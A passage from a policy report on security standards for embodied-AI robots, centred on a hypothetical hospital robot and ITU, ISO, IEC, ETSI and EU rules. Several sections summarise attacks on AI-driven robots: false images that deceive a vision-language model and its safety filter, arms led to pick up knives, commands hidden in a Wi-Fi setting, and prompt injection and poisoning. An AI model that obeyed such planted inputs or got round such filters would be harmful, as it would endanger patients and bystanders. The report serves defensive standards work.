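These experiments tested ordinary hazards, and deliberate attacks can be more dangerous. AEGIS uses cameras and a vision-language model to find the obstacle, so one false image might deceive both the robot's model and its filter. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of radio networks, notes that existing guarantees for such monitors assume measurement errors are zero or random. *Not an Accident* (2026) finds that safety filters for humanoids can fail when someone deliberately creates the dangerous situation. The hospital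 robot's last barrier should therefore have its own sensors, wired directly to the brakes, and limits that nobody can change over a network.

### Harms that movement limits miss

Movement limits can't detect whether an action makes sense. *RedVLA* (2026) tested real robot arms on simple jobs, such as putting a cup on a bowl, with a knife placed on the object the arm was meant to pick up. The arms picked up the knife in two of three tasks, and unsafe outcomes exceeded 80% over 10 trials per task. The arms had no independent limiter, but one that checked only speed, force and reach would probably have allowed the movement, since picking up a knife can look much like picking up a cup. A stricter limit for sharp objects would require the safety function to recognise them, which would make it more complex and easier to fool.

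Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *LIBERO-Safety* that simulated robot arms often moved to the wrong object without colliding with anything, particularly when several objects looked alike. When they asked two AI models for robots to judge whether instructions were safe, the models refused only 20% and 36% of the most subtly dangerous ones. The hospital robot could do more harm by delivering the wrong medicine than by bumping into something. Checking barcodes at the pharmacy and again at the bedside would catch many such errors without relying on the robot's model.

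### IEC TS 63074 and learned behaviour

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), technical specification TS 63074, covers attacks that could stop a machine's safety functions from working, including attacks that reach the safety controls through other parts of the machine. It uses the relevant parts of the IEC 62443 series on industrial security. Its countermeasures cover authentication and availability, so engineers have to consider the two together. The 2023 edition added a clause on "protection against corruption", a term also used in the EU Machinery Regulation, with headings on wireless communication and remote access. The German version came out in September 2025, according to VDE's *Security aspects related to functional safety of safety-related control systems* (2025).

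The specification also has a clause on maintaining security measures and an annex on events that should trigger a new security risk assessment, both of which are relevant to patching. It does not cover deliberate hardware changes, such as rewiring a sensor, or security requirements for the design of individual safety devices.

Its scope, definitions and clause headings do not mention AI or learned behaviour. This leaves a gap when a compromised model hurts someone while every safety function works as designed, as could happen with the knife. A walking robot has the opposite problem, because its learned balancing software becomes part of the safety function. IEC refers engineers to established methods for rating safety functions, but those methods need failure data that nobody has for such software. A standard for embodied AI systems could narrow the gap by requiring a new risk assessment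 for every model update. It could also require manufacturers to show which safety functions still work when the model is switched off or controlled by an attacker.

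## What is the International Telecommunication Union drafting?

ITU is drafting two security standards that could apply to the hospital robot: X.sg-eAI, on embodied AI, and X.sf-pAI, on "physical AI". It is also close to approving a third, X.2211, on AI systems in general. Study Group 17 is responsible for all three. ITU restricts the drafts to its members, so non-members can judge them only by public summaries, document titles and meeting reports.

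### The history of X.sg-eAI

The earliest public trace of X.sg-eAI is ITU's *Output* (2025), the catalogue entry for the document that proposed the work. Its first version dates from 25 August 2025, with revisions on 4 and 5 September, during a working-party meeting. ITU registered the item on 22 September and lists five supporters:

- China Unicom, a mobile operator;
- ZTE, which makes telecom equipment;
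- Ant Group, a payments and technology company;
- MIIT, China's industry ministry;
- ETRI, a South Korean research institute.

None of the five is mainly a robot manufacturer.

Study groups divide their work into standing teams called Questions. X.sg-eAI began in Question 7, which covers secure application services. In December 2025, Study Group 17 proposed a new Question 16 for AI security. ITU (2026) announced on 27 April that every member state that replied had approved the proposal. X.sg-eAI moved to Question 16. Jae Hoon Nah, one of the draft's three editors, also helps lead that Question, according to ITU.

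On 9 December 2025, Study Group 17 told Study Group 21, the multimedia group, about the draft in a liaison statement, a formal letter between standards groups (ITU's *LS/o on new work item of X.sg-eAI* (2025)). Study Group 21 had written F.748.66, the general standard on embodied AI, and its members had agreed on the text in October. The letter therefore came too late to add security requirements to F.748.66, which was approved five days later.

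On 19 May 2026, CAICT, a Chinese research academy, proposed new content for clause 9.2, "Security guidelines for capability layer" (ITU's *X.sg-eAI* (2026)). The editor's first revision of the whole text is dated a week later. A second revision followed on 21 August. ITU's *2nd revised baseline text for X.sg-eAI* (2026) lists Soonchunhyang University in South Korea as its source.

Study Group 17's working parties then met in Chongqing, China, from 7 to 11 September. On the second day, the meeting's document list, ITU's *Documentos Temporales* (2026), showed a number reserved for the editor's version of the second revision, but no document. There seems to be no public account of what the meeting decided about X.sg-eAI. ITU's *Reports* (2026) lists the responsible working party's report by title only.

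The draft was probably not a priority there, because Question 16 planned to concentrate on texts due in January 2027 and X.sg-eAI is due in October 2027 (ITU). The AI security workshop on the opening day was about agentic AI, though Feng Gao of China Unicom, another of the draft's editors, spoke at it (ITU).

### What outsiders can and cannot tell about the draft

| Public fact | Reasonable inference | Unknown |
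|---|---|---|
| The title promises requirements and guidelines | The text separates duties from advice | Whether a laboratory could test the requirements |
| The summary names operational failures, data breaches and decision biases as security threats | The draft covers some faults as well as attacks | Whether it covers prompt injection, backdoors or deliberate delay |
| The summary warns of physical damage and personal injury | Some requirements aim to prevent injury | Whether a robot must be able to stop without its server |
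| CAICT proposed guidelines for a "capability layer" in clause 9.2 | Clause 9 gives guidelines layer by layer | What the other layers are, and whether the editors accepted CAICT's text |

The term "capability layer" may cause confusion because F.748.66 has no layer of that name. CAICT could mean the functional layer in F.748.66, or X.sg-eAI could divide the machine differently. If the layers differ, a manufacturer that wants to comply with both documents would have to work out which requirements apply to which parts. The editors could avoid this by adopting the layers of F.748.66 or including a table that matches the two schemes.

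The list of threats also includes both attacks and faults. For example, unrepresentative training data may cause a biased decision without an attacker, so the draft has to specify which threats testers should treat as attacks.

The summary does not mention networks, edge servers, software updates or emergency stops. This is only weak evidence that the draft omits them, since a summary has room for only a few topics. The file sizes add little evidence, because a single diagram can change a file's size more than several pages of text. The Word document grew from about 147 kilobytes in September 2025 to 237 in the first revision, then shrank to 217 in the August submission.

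### How a contribution becomes a Recommendation

To start work on a subject, a member proposes a new work item and finds supporters for it. Study Group 17 accepted 55 of 65 proposals in December 2025 (ITU) and 71 of 78 in June 2026, so a place on the work programme means members are willing to discuss a subject, not that they agree on a text.

Editors then keep a "baseline text", the current agreed draft. Members propose changes in written contributions, such as CAICT's on clause 9.2. The Question discusses them, and the editors add the changes it accepts to the next revision. This can take many rounds. By the Chongqing meeting, a draft on software updates for connected vehicles had reached its ninth revision, and X.sg-eAI its second.

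Once members consider a draft mature, it goes through one of two approval procedures. X.sg-eAI follows the alternative approval process (AAP), and X.sf-pAI follows the traditional approval process (TAP), which ITU uses mainly for texts that may affect policy or regulation.

| | Alternative process (X.sg-eAI) | Traditional process (X.sf-pAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision that ends drafting | Consent | Determination |
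| Next step | "Last Call" for comments from member states and member companies | Formal consultation of member states |
| Final approval | Without another meeting, if nobody raises a substantive objection | At a later study group meeting |
| Recent example | F.748.66, 58 days from consent to approval | X.2105, on software supply chains, about six months from determination to approval |

In the traditional process, ITU consults governments on whether the study group may consider a text for approval at its next meeting, according to an ITU circular. This gives governments more control but makes approval take longer. Most texts that reach this stage are approved. At its meetings in December 2025 and June 2026, Study Group 17 approved 20 texts under the traditional process and turned down one, on digital watermarking.

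X.sg-eAI may be on the faster route mainly because it started in Question 7, which uses the alternative process by default, and kept that process when it moved. X.sf-pAI began in Question 16, which uses the traditional process by default. The difference therefore does not show that ITU's members expect one text to influence regulation more than the other.

Under these procedures, a draft's target date may mark a step before approval. Study Group 17 determined X.2211 in June 2026, its target date, but did not approve it then. If the dates for the other drafts work the same way, members would consent to X.sg-eAI in October 2027 and could approve it around the end of that year. X.sf-pAI, due in the last quarter of 2028, would probably not be approved until 2029.

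### X.sf-pAI and X.2211

Study Group 17 added X.sf-pAI, *Security framework for physical AI systems*, to its programme in June 2026, nine months after X.sg-eAI. The framework's stated scope is AI combined with sensing and movement in the physical world, including vehicles, robots, drones, medical devices, industrial automation and "smart infrastructure". X.2211, *Security requirements for artificial intelligence systems* (2023), describes requirements for six stages in the life of any AI system: planning, data preparation, model design, training, deployment, and operation with maintenance.

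| | X.sg-eAI | X.sf-pAI | X.2211 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Embodied AI systems | Physical AI systems | AI systems in general |
| Registered | September 2025 | June 2026 | September 2023 |
| Supporters | China Unicom, ZTE, MIIT, Ant Group, ETRI | South Korea, Soonchunhyang University, KISA (South Korea's internet security agency) | South Korea, Soonchunhyang University, ETRI, KISA |
| Groups to consult | Study Group 21 | Three ITU study groups, ISO/IEC committees on security and AI, IEC, IETF, ETSI | Study Group 13, the same ISO/IEC committees, ETSI's AI security group |
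| Stage | Drafting, due October 2027 | Drafting, due late 2028 | Determined in June 2026, awaiting approval |

X.2211 makes sense as a basis for the other two. For the hospital robot, it could cover how the developer collects training data, trains the model and monitors it in service. Its summary does not mention movement or injury, so a robot standard would still have to cover what happens when the model controls an arm. X.2211 was awaiting approval on 15 October 2026, and Study Group 17 could approve it at the January meeting.

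The overlap between X.sg-eAI and X.sf-pAI is much harder to justify. Both analyse threats and set security requirements for machines that perceive, decide and act, and the hospital robot appears to fall under both. The description of Question 16 lists physical AI and embodied AI as separate subjects without explaining the difference. According to the summary of X.sf-pAI, existing standards, including those from NIST and ISO/IEC, offer no integrated approach, but the summary does not mention the embodied AI draft in the same Question.

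The two drafts differ in some ways. A building's AI-controlled ventilation would probably count as physical AI, but few people would call it an embodied AI system. X.sf-pAI also includes communication networks in the attack surface. Assessors are meant to use its requirements to verify that a system conforms, an aim missing from the summary of X.sg-eAI.

The same people work on both drafts, although the supporters look like two national camps. Soonchunhyang University backs X.sf-pAI and submitted the August revision of X.sg-eAI. South Korea submitted its first revision of X.sf-pAI three days later, according to the ITU (2026) document record. The participants are therefore well placed to keep the texts consistent.

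Without that coordination, a manufacturer might have to document the same robot twice, using different terms and threat lists. It seems better to finish X.sg-eAI first, and limit it to machines that move or handle things, than to merge the drafts, which could delay requirements for robots by a year or more. X.sf-pAI could then adopt X.sg-eAI's requirements by reference and add requirements for buildings, power grids and other fixed systems.

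### Study Group 21's work on embodied AI

Study Group 17 is writing security requirements, while Study Group 21 is doing preparatory work for standards on how embodied AI systems operate. In October 2025, Study Group 21 set up a temporary group to consider its next steps. ITU's *SG21 ad hoc group on Embodied AI future directions (AHG-EAI)* (2025) lists ideas for that group to explore, including security and privacy gaps and the creation of a new focus group.

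According to ITU, Study Group 21 created this focus group, FG-EAI, on 19 February 2026. Non-members can take part. The group does preparatory studies but cannot approve Recommendations. Its terms of reference give it one year from its first meeting, with a possible extension. It held its third meeting in Hangzhou, China, in October.

Security has no clear place in the focus group. None of its nine working groups has "security" in its name, and the terms of reference mention safety and privacy but not security. As of 23 July 2026, ITU's *Agreed and updated work programme, including latest references* (2026) listed 22 planned documents, none with security in its title. The closest is a report on "dependability and operability". Members may be leaving security to Study Group 17.

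That division of labour could create problems, because some of the focus group's documents will affect security anyway. Editors from Huawei, China Telecom and China Mobile are writing an architecture that divides work among the cloud, edge servers and the robot. If the architecture requires the edge server to detect people, while X.sg-eAI requires the robot to detect them on board, a manufacturer could not follow both. A Unitree employee is helping to edit another document, on managing the data that embodied AI systems use. Study Group 17 could also benefit from Unitree's experience with Bluetooth setup and firmware flaws.

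ITU also opens the wrong group to outside experts. They can join the focus group, which has no security document, but only members can read the security draft, X.sg-eAI. The researchers who found the flaws in Unitree's robots would be useful reviewers of the draft, but they would need an invitation or a member's help to read it. ITU does sometimes invite outsiders, and 37 invited experts took part in Study Group 17's meeting in December 2025.

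### Should a telecom body lead this work?

The main argument for involving ITU is that it works on the technologies that connect a robot to other systems. In TelecomTV's *What's the point of the ITU in cybersecurity?*, a representative of Study Group 17 says the group covers 5G, 6G, identity management, cloud computing, the internet of things and post-quantum cryptography. A hospital robot needs nearly all of these. The group also maintains X.509, the standard format for digital certificates.

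Study Group 17 also writes standards for connected vehicles under its Question 13, including ways to evaluate systems that detect intrusions inside a car. Vehicles and robots share many security problems, such as protecting remote updates and the computers that control motors, so X.sg-eAI could reuse some of this work.

Governments have a direct role at ITU, which may help a standard spread to countries with few robotics companies. The June 2026 meeting had 410 participants from 54 countries. ITU publishes most finished Recommendations for free, whereas ISO and IEC sell most of their standards. A small manufacturer, or a researcher checking its claims, could therefore read the final X.sg-eAI without paying.

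The main argument against ITU drafting these requirements is that network specialists may not know when it is dangerous for a machine to stop, or how much force a robot arm can safely apply. Most of that expertise is in the ISO and IEC committees on robots and machinery. X.sg-eAI lists only Study Group 21 as a group to consult. The list in X.sf-pAI is much longer and includes IEC, but not ISO's robotics committee. Without advice from the ISO and IEC committees, either draft might require a robot to shut down whenever it detects an intruder, even where stopping is dangerous.

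Another objection is that a few countries submit most of the contributions. Chinese and South Korean members accounted for about 72% of the contributions to Study Group 17's December 2025 meeting and 68% in June 2026. The United States accounted for 4 of 221 in December and 1 of 221 in June. Companies elsewhere may largely ignore a standard they did not help write. But these figures measure the number of documents, not their quality or influence, and they cover all of the group's work. Several of the manufacturers whose robots most need better security are also based in China. American companies do take part when a subject matters to them. ITU's *Contributions* (2026) lists a proposal from Amazon, Cisco and the United Kingdom on formats for cybersecurity data.

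The amount of work is a more immediate concern. Study Group 17 added 71 items in June 2026, including 18 in Question 16, most of them about AI agents and language models. Each draft needs people to read it closely, which leaves them less time for drafts on robots. The overlap between X.sg-eAI and X.sf-pAI suggests that members can start new items faster than they can coordinate them. Study Groups 13, 20 and 21 also have work that ITU considers relevant to embodied AI, which adds to the coordination needed.

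ITU is well suited to lead on identity, updates, network links and edge servers, but poorly suited to decide how a robot moves, grips or stops. X.sg-eAI could require that security measures never disable a safety function, and refer to ISO and IEC standards for what those functions must do. Study Group 17 would need to involve the robotics and machinery committees well before October 2027, because there is little room to change the text after consent.

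## What are other standards bodies writing, and where are the gaps?

Alongside ITU's drafts, ISO and IEC have published safety standards for robots and a security series for industrial control systems, and ETSI and ISO/IEC have added documents on AI models. None of them covers the whole hospital robot or clearly addresses a manipulated model that sends harmful but well-formed commands to the motors.

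### Factory robots

ISO 10218 applies to industrial robots in workplaces that exclude the public. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that build robots into production lines. The 2025 editions replaced those of 2011. According to its foreword, Part 1 now includes cybersecurity "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". That wording covers an intruder who can raise a robot's speed, but probably not one who steals video of the workers around it.

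The main cybersecurity clause in Part 1 takes up less than a page, and another clause covers security information in the instruction handbook. Part 2 has its own cybersecurity clause, according to IDEC, a maker of industrial controls. *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an ELE Times article from the chip maker Analog Devices by a member of the ISO committee, explains that manufacturers now have to assess cybersecurity risks. The standard refers them to IEC TS 63074, which relies on IEC 62443.

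A requirement to assess risks is weaker than a requirement to fix a particular flaw. A tester can check that an assessment exists, but two manufacturers could assess the same open Bluetooth link and only one might secure it. The committee member would have liked more emphasis on IEC 62443 and describes the security information in ISO 10218 as limited. The committee is preparing further guidance, ISO's *Robotics — Safety design for industrial robot systems* (2026), but it is a technical report, so it will contain advice rather than requirements.

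ISO 10218 is much more exact about random failures. The 2011 edition by default required safety functions to tolerate a single fault, typically with a duplicate channel. The new edition lets a manufacturer omit the duplicate if the calculated rate of dangerous failures is no higher than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one in about 258 years of continuous operation. The calculation does not cover attacks. A single channel may be easier to attack than two, although two channels that run the same software would share its flaws.

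The new edition also adds requirements for sending safety messages over a network. They focus on the "black channel" method, in which the devices at each end check every message instead of relying on the network between them. PROFIsafe, the protocol in the Siemens work cell, uses this method, but a forged message can still pass its checks.

Small robots get some allowances, within limits that the committee member gives as 10 kilograms, 250 millimetres per second and 50 newtons of force. If only software enforces the speed limit, an intruder who raises that limit could take the robot outside the class its manufacturer designed it for.

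The hospital robot falls outside ISO 10218. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the standard's two editions and finds a more detailed list of exclusions in the new one, including healthcare robots, service robots that interact with the public, and applications with mobile platforms. The hospital robot's arm might be a factory model that complies with Part 1, but Part 1 treats a robot as an incomplete machine, so the arm's compliance would not extend to the finished product.

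### Service robots

ISO 13482 is a better fit for the hospital robot. The current edition, from 2014, covers personal care robots. Its draft replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers personal and professional service robots that travel at up to 20 kilometres per hour. The hospital robot's top speed is 5.4 kilometres per hour. The draft excludes medical devices, but a robot that only carries trays probably isn't one.

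The draft adds a clause on cybersecurity and data privacy. Its headings list measures for data security, access privileges and stable operation. Other clauses cover unauthorised use, control of several robots from one command device, work with lifts, and hazards from autonomous decisions. Several of these topics match weaknesses that researchers have found in real robots. But the security clause is at most two pages long, and the draft's list of essential references includes neither IEC TS 63074 nor any part of IEC 62443. A factory robot's manufacturer is therefore referred to detailed security requirements, but the hospital robot's manufacturer might not be.

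National bodies voted on the draft between August and November 2024. By mid-2026 it was a final draft awaiting formal approval, according to ISO's list of robotics projects. Until ISO publishes it, the hospital robot's most relevant safety standard is the 2014 edition, which lacks the new security clause.

### Robots that have to balance

ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for balancing robots because older standards don't cover them. BSI, the British standards body (not the German agency with the same initials), explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots with actively controlled stability, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply in industrial settings.

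The project was still at the committee-draft stage in mid-2026, and a second part, on integration, was planned. Its public summary does not mention security. The project covers intended use and certain kinds of "reasonably foreseeable" misuse, a term that machine safety engineers usually apply to predictable behaviour, such as a worker reaching past a guard. After UniPwn and UniBLEed, a manufacturer could hardly call a Bluetooth attack unforeseeable, but it could still argue that an attack is not misuse in this sense. The committee could resolve this by naming unauthorised control as a hazard.

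The standard also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. It would not cover a humanoid that someone always steers remotely, even though an attacker who hijacked the remote link could make the robot fall on someone. It would still cover a robot that normally walks by itself and accepts remote control only when it gets stuck.

A walking hospital robot would have to rely on ISO 13482 instead. The 2024 draft addresses falls, with clauses on stability control and on instability while carrying loads or during a collision. It is less clear whether those clauses are adequate for a machine that collapses without power.

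### Industrial control and the four security levels

IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial automation and control systems, such as those in factories and power plants. It divides a site into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which connect the zones. The hospital could treat its robots as one zone, the edge server as another and the radio link as a conduit.

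The series grades protection by the kind of attacker it should withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Example for the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes harm casually or by accident | A visitor touches an unlocked control screen |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation | Someone runs a published attack program |
| 3 | A deliberate attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources, specialist skills and moderate motivation | A criminal group finds a new flaw in the middleware |
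| 4 | A deliberate attacker with sophisticated means, extended resources, specialist skills and high motivation | A hostile state targets the hospital |

Within a zone, the hospital can set a different target level for each of the series' seven groups of requirements: authentication, control of use, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, response to events and availability of resources. It might ask for level 3 on authentication and control of use, because a failure there could let someone move the robot, and level 2 on confidentiality. It then compares its targets with the levels the product can support and the levels the finished installation achieves.

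This is more useful than a single label such as "secure", but the levels depend on attackers' skills, and the skill an attack requires can drop suddenly. Discovering UniPwn took specialists, but once a proof of concept was public, someone with general skills could try the attack. A robot that withstands level 2 attackers when bought may therefore fail against them a year later, even if it hasn't changed.

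Some of the technical requirements fit robots well. The part on system requirements, from 2013, requires validation of input that affects the control system's actions, which should have caught the commands that UniPwn hid in a Wi-Fi setting. It also requires that outputs can go to a predetermined state when an attack prevents normal operation. A predetermined state works for a valve or a wheeled robot, but the right state for a humanoid depends on where its feet are at that moment.

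The main limitation is that this part predates VLA models. A photograph of a false sign is valid input, and none of the seven groups covers whether a model may obey the sign. Because the series was written for industry, the hospital has no automatic reason to use it and would have to name the parts and levels it wants in its purchasing contract.

### Security of AI models

ETSI EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), covers attacks that IEC 62443 does not, such as data poisoning and prompt injection. It groups 13 principles into five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, it builds on the UK government's code of practice and on guidelines from British and American security agencies. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave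 national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

It assigns most duties to developers, system operators or data custodians, who control the data a model uses. Several mandatory provisions would help secure the hospital robot:

- A company that uses a released model has to rerun evaluations on it, which would apply to a robot maker that downloads an open VLA model.
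- Developers have to publish digital fingerprints of the model components they supply, so that the hospital can check what it received.
- An AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that its job requires, so the delivery model should not be able to unlock the pharmacy.
- Developers have to manage the risk from functions nobody needs. If nurses send orders by tablet, the robot's model has no need to take spoken instructions, and removing that ability would block attacks by loudspeaker.

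Other provisions are less firm. ETSI requires the hospital to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends analysing the logs, doing new security testing after a major model update, and being able to restore a known good state. Its broadest requirement is that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". It attaches no test or success rate to this, so a developer might claim to comply whether its model fails in 2% of attack trials or in half of them.

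The provisions do not mention movement or injury. ETSI defines end-users as employees and consumers who use an AI system, and "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems". Read literally, neither definition includes a patient whom the robot knocks over, because the patient does not use the robot and is directly affected by it. This looks like a drafting slip, but it matters because ETSI recommends support after a security incident only for these two groups.

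ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on many of the same topics. The standard, ISO/IEC's *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), came out on 14 October 2026, four years after work began. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, it covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, prompt injection and model theft. About a page on each threat explains the attack, its consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps attacks to stages of a system's life and to the assets at risk.

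A robot maker could use EN 304 223 to decide what it has to do and ISO/IEC 27090 to learn about the attacks. A hospital could not use ISO/IEC 27090 to settle a dispute with its supplier, because the document only gives guidance and sets no requirements that the supplier could breach. ISO27001security also criticises it for largely disregarding accidents and insider threats. Both omissions matter in a hospital, where a technician with a valid login may be the easiest person to bribe or deceive.

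American bodies contribute less directly. ETSI's references on threat analysis include a classification of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency. According to ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore, NIST has also developed widely used test methods for robots, and the robotics work of IEEE, the engineers' association, covers safety, interoperability and performance. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *New U.S. Standard Sets Benchmark for Industrial Robot Safety* (2025) reports that the updated US national standard for factory robots includes new cybersecurity provisions.

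### China's standard system

China has a national plan for standards on humanoid robots and embodied AI, but it is not itself a standard that a product can meet. TechNode reports that officials presented the plan, the *Humanoid Robot and Embodied Intelligence Standard System (2026 edition)*, in Beijing. It covers the whole supply chain and life cycle of humanoid robots, with standards for core technologies, complete systems, applications, and safety and ethics.

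Any security standards would probably belong under "safety and ethics", since Chinese uses one word for safety and security. This could help if the same experts consider attacks and accidents together, but it could also leave security as a minor topic within safety. TechNode's report names no individual security standard, so manufacturers cannot yet use the plan to decide how to protect a robot's updates or middleware.

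The plan may still influence products abroad. China's industry ministry set up a standards committee for humanoid robots and embodied AI in late 2025, and it supports ITU's X.sg-eAI. China also leads ISO's new project on datasets for humanoids. A requirement Chinese manufacturers adopt at home could therefore appear in an international draft soon afterwards.

### The five gaps in Singapore's white paper

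The June 2026 white paper from ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore, with Singapore's standards council as a joint developer, is the broadest account of what standards for embodied AI are missing. It identifies five gaps:

1. data governance and privacy;
2. AI safety and reliability in companies' systems;
3. workplace safety and risk management;
4. interoperability and middleware;
5. quality and performance certification.

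The white paper doesn't list security as a separate gap but covers it mainly under the second gap, where it finds that treating functional safety (the reliability of a machine's safety functions) and cybersecurity separately "fails to address combined cyber-physical risks". It recommends assessing both kinds of risk together, providing secure updates and detecting unusual behaviour.

This criticism is somewhat too strong for factory robots, because ISO 10218 now requires a cybersecurity risk assessment and refers to a specification that connects the two fields. The criticism fits the hospital robot better. The white paper also argues that ISO 10218 still mainly addresses fixed, pre-programmed robots and does not account for VLA systems that keep learning while in use. This concern remains valid even though many VLA models don't learn while they work, because an update can change a robot's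 behaviour just as much.

The ISO committee member says it is "always controversial" whether a safety standard should include cybersecurity. One argument for keeping them apart is that safety standards are revised slowly. Fourteen years passed between editions of ISO 10218, and detailed rules on encryption could be obsolete long before the next one. The argument for combining them is that a safety engineer who never sees the security analysis may plan only for random faults. Singapore's TR 68 series for self-driving vehicles covers both functional safety and cybersecurity. For robots, the safety standard could state which functions must survive an attack, and a security standard that can be revised more often could specify the techniques.

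The fourth gap concerns middleware, which the white paper calls a shared attack surface on which security controls vary widely. In 2018, robots from different manufacturers brought each other to a standstill in the corridors of Changi General Hospital in Singapore because they had no common way to communicate. This led to Open-RMF, free software that coordinates mixed fleets and their use of lifts and doors. An attacker who broke into shared coordination software could affect every manufacturer's robots in the building.

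The white paper is not binding, and its industry evidence comes from one workshop in Singapore. ASTM may turn some of the paper's proposals into test methods through its robotics committee (F45) and F50, a committee on AI in manufacturing that started work in June 2026. The two sides expect to start with datasets and data governance, so methods that combine safety and security may come later.

### Which document covers which part of the hospital robot?

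| Part | Main documents | Where they overlap | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | ISO 13482, IEC TS 63074 | Unauthorised access to controls, once the new ISO 13482 is out | Attacks on the learned balance of a walking version |
| Middleware | None written for robot middleware, though IEC 62443 could apply | None | Which programs may send commands to the motors |
| Model | ETSI EN 304 223, ISO/IEC 27090 | Poisoning, prompt injection, model theft | Which movements a manipulated model can cause |
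| Network | 3GPP's 5G specification, IEC 62443 | Authentication and encryption | How the robot should move when someone jams the link |
| Edge server | ETSI EN 304 223, ITU's X.1648 | Protection of data | How late an answer may arrive |
| Operator | ETSI EN 304 223, IEC 62443 | Access rights, logs, incident plans | Duties towards bystanders |

Middleware is the clearest gap because researchers have repeatedly broken into robots through it. ISO is close to finishing ISO 21423, which covers communications and interoperability, but only for industrial mobile robots. IEC 62443 could require authentication between programs in the hospital robot, but its terms are general. The manufacturer would have to work out how they apply to a system such as ROS 2, where dozens of programs may exchange messages many times a second.

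Two documents already describe poisoning and prompt injection attacks on AI models, and ITU's X.2211, which covers AI systems in general, will be a third. But a developer who followed all their advice on training data still might not know how fast a robot's arm may move near a patient. The ISO 13482 committee has that expertise, but its draft has only a short clause on security.

The remaining gaps mostly concern time and movement. A network engineer may see a two-second delay as poor service, and a safety engineer may assume that commands always arrive. Neither the 5G specification nor ETSI's AI standard includes a requirement or recommendation that the hospital robot's manufacturer treat the delay as a hazard.

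### How do the bodies coordinate?

Standards committees usually coordinate through liaisons, which let one committee read another's documents. ISO's robotics committee has liaisons with the ISO/IEC committee on AI, ISO's committee on machinery safety, IEC's subcommittee on industrial networks, and IEEE. It lists no liaison with ITU or with the ISO/IEC security committee that wrote ISO/IEC 27090. The ITU drafts don't list the robotics committee either, so ITU and the robotics committee have no formal channel to each other. None of the robotics committee's 16 working groups has "security" in its name.

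Some standards bodies go further by voting on a joint text. ISO and the European committee CEN prepared ISO 10218-1 together and are processing ISO 13482 in parallel. According to DIN, the German standards institute, CEN began work on adopting the balancing-robot standard in January 2026. A joint ISO and IEC group handles medical robots. These arrangements prevent a European standard from contradicting an international one, but they bring in security experts only if members send them.

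Shared members can sometimes make up for a missing liaison. The committee member from Analog Devices also works on IEC's general standard for functional safety and acts as liaison between two IEC subcommittees. Someone in that position can spot a contradiction between standards before publication. But coordination then depends on a few volunteers and ends when their employers stop paying for travel.

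### What does duplication cost manufacturers?

Manufacturers may have to do the same analysis several times. A company that sells the same arm for factories and for hospital robots may need a security risk assessment under ISO 10218, another under the new ISO 13482, a threat model under EN 304 223, and another assessment if a customer asks for IEC 62443. If it sells five products and prepares separate evidence for all four documents, it needs 20 sets of evidence. It could instead prepare one evidence file per product and one table per document showing where the evidence is, for a total of nine items. This would also reduce the work for every major update that requires a new assessment.

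Inconsistent terms across the standards add to the work. In ISO 10218, an operator is an adult who works with the robot. ETSI's "system operator" is an organisation, such as a hospital, which IEC 62443 calls the "asset owner". If a supplier copies the sentence "the operator shall report alarms" from a document that uses ETSI's meaning into one that uses ISO 10218's, the duty could shift from the hospital to a nurse.

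ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore also report that, without common rules, integrators redo their work for each site and custom clauses on data can prolong purchasing. Their white paper doesn't estimate the cost of either problem. Large manufacturers can assign staff to each committee and each customer's questionnaire, so the lack of common rules probably hurts small manufacturers most.

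ISO has started to reduce duplication among its robotics standards. Its *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft as of April 2026, would collect the safety requirements that industrial and service robots share. Its force will be limited because, under ISO's hierarchy, a standard for a particular type of machine takes precedence over a general one where they differ. If the common text required authentication before movement, the committees for factory, service and balancing robots could cite it instead of writing their own versions. The editors of X.sg-eAI could also cite it, and add a table that matches their requirements to those of IEC 62443 and EN 304 223.

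## What do laws already require?

Four European Union laws set, or will soon set, security duties for the hospital robot, wherever its manufacturer is based. Since 28 July 2026, the United States has barred most new robot models made abroad, but the ban sets no security requirements for robots made domestically. An ITU Recommendation has no legal force in either place, though an EU procedure can give a voluntary standard something close to legal force.

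### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

EU product laws set general goals, called essential requirements, such as protecting a product from unauthorised access. The European Commission asks one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard with the technical detail. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the standard counts as a harmonised standard. A robot that complies with it has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that the robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

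The standard is still voluntary, because a manufacturer may prove compliance in another way. That usually takes more work, and for some products it means paying an outside assessor.

The Commission can also accept a standard only in part. In January 2025 it listed the EN 18031 series, on the security of connected radio equipment, with restrictions. The series allows devices whose users can choose not to set a password, but a manufacturer that relies on this option gets no presumption of conformity.

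ITU is not one of the three European bodies, so X.sg-eAI cannot become a harmonised standard unless one of them adopts its content at the Commission's request.

### Four EU laws and the hospital robot

| Law | Main security demand | Applies from | Supporting standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio equipment rules | Protect networks and personal data | 1 August 2025 | EN 18031, listed with restrictions |
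| Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design, updates and handling of flaws | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for the rest | 41 standards requested |
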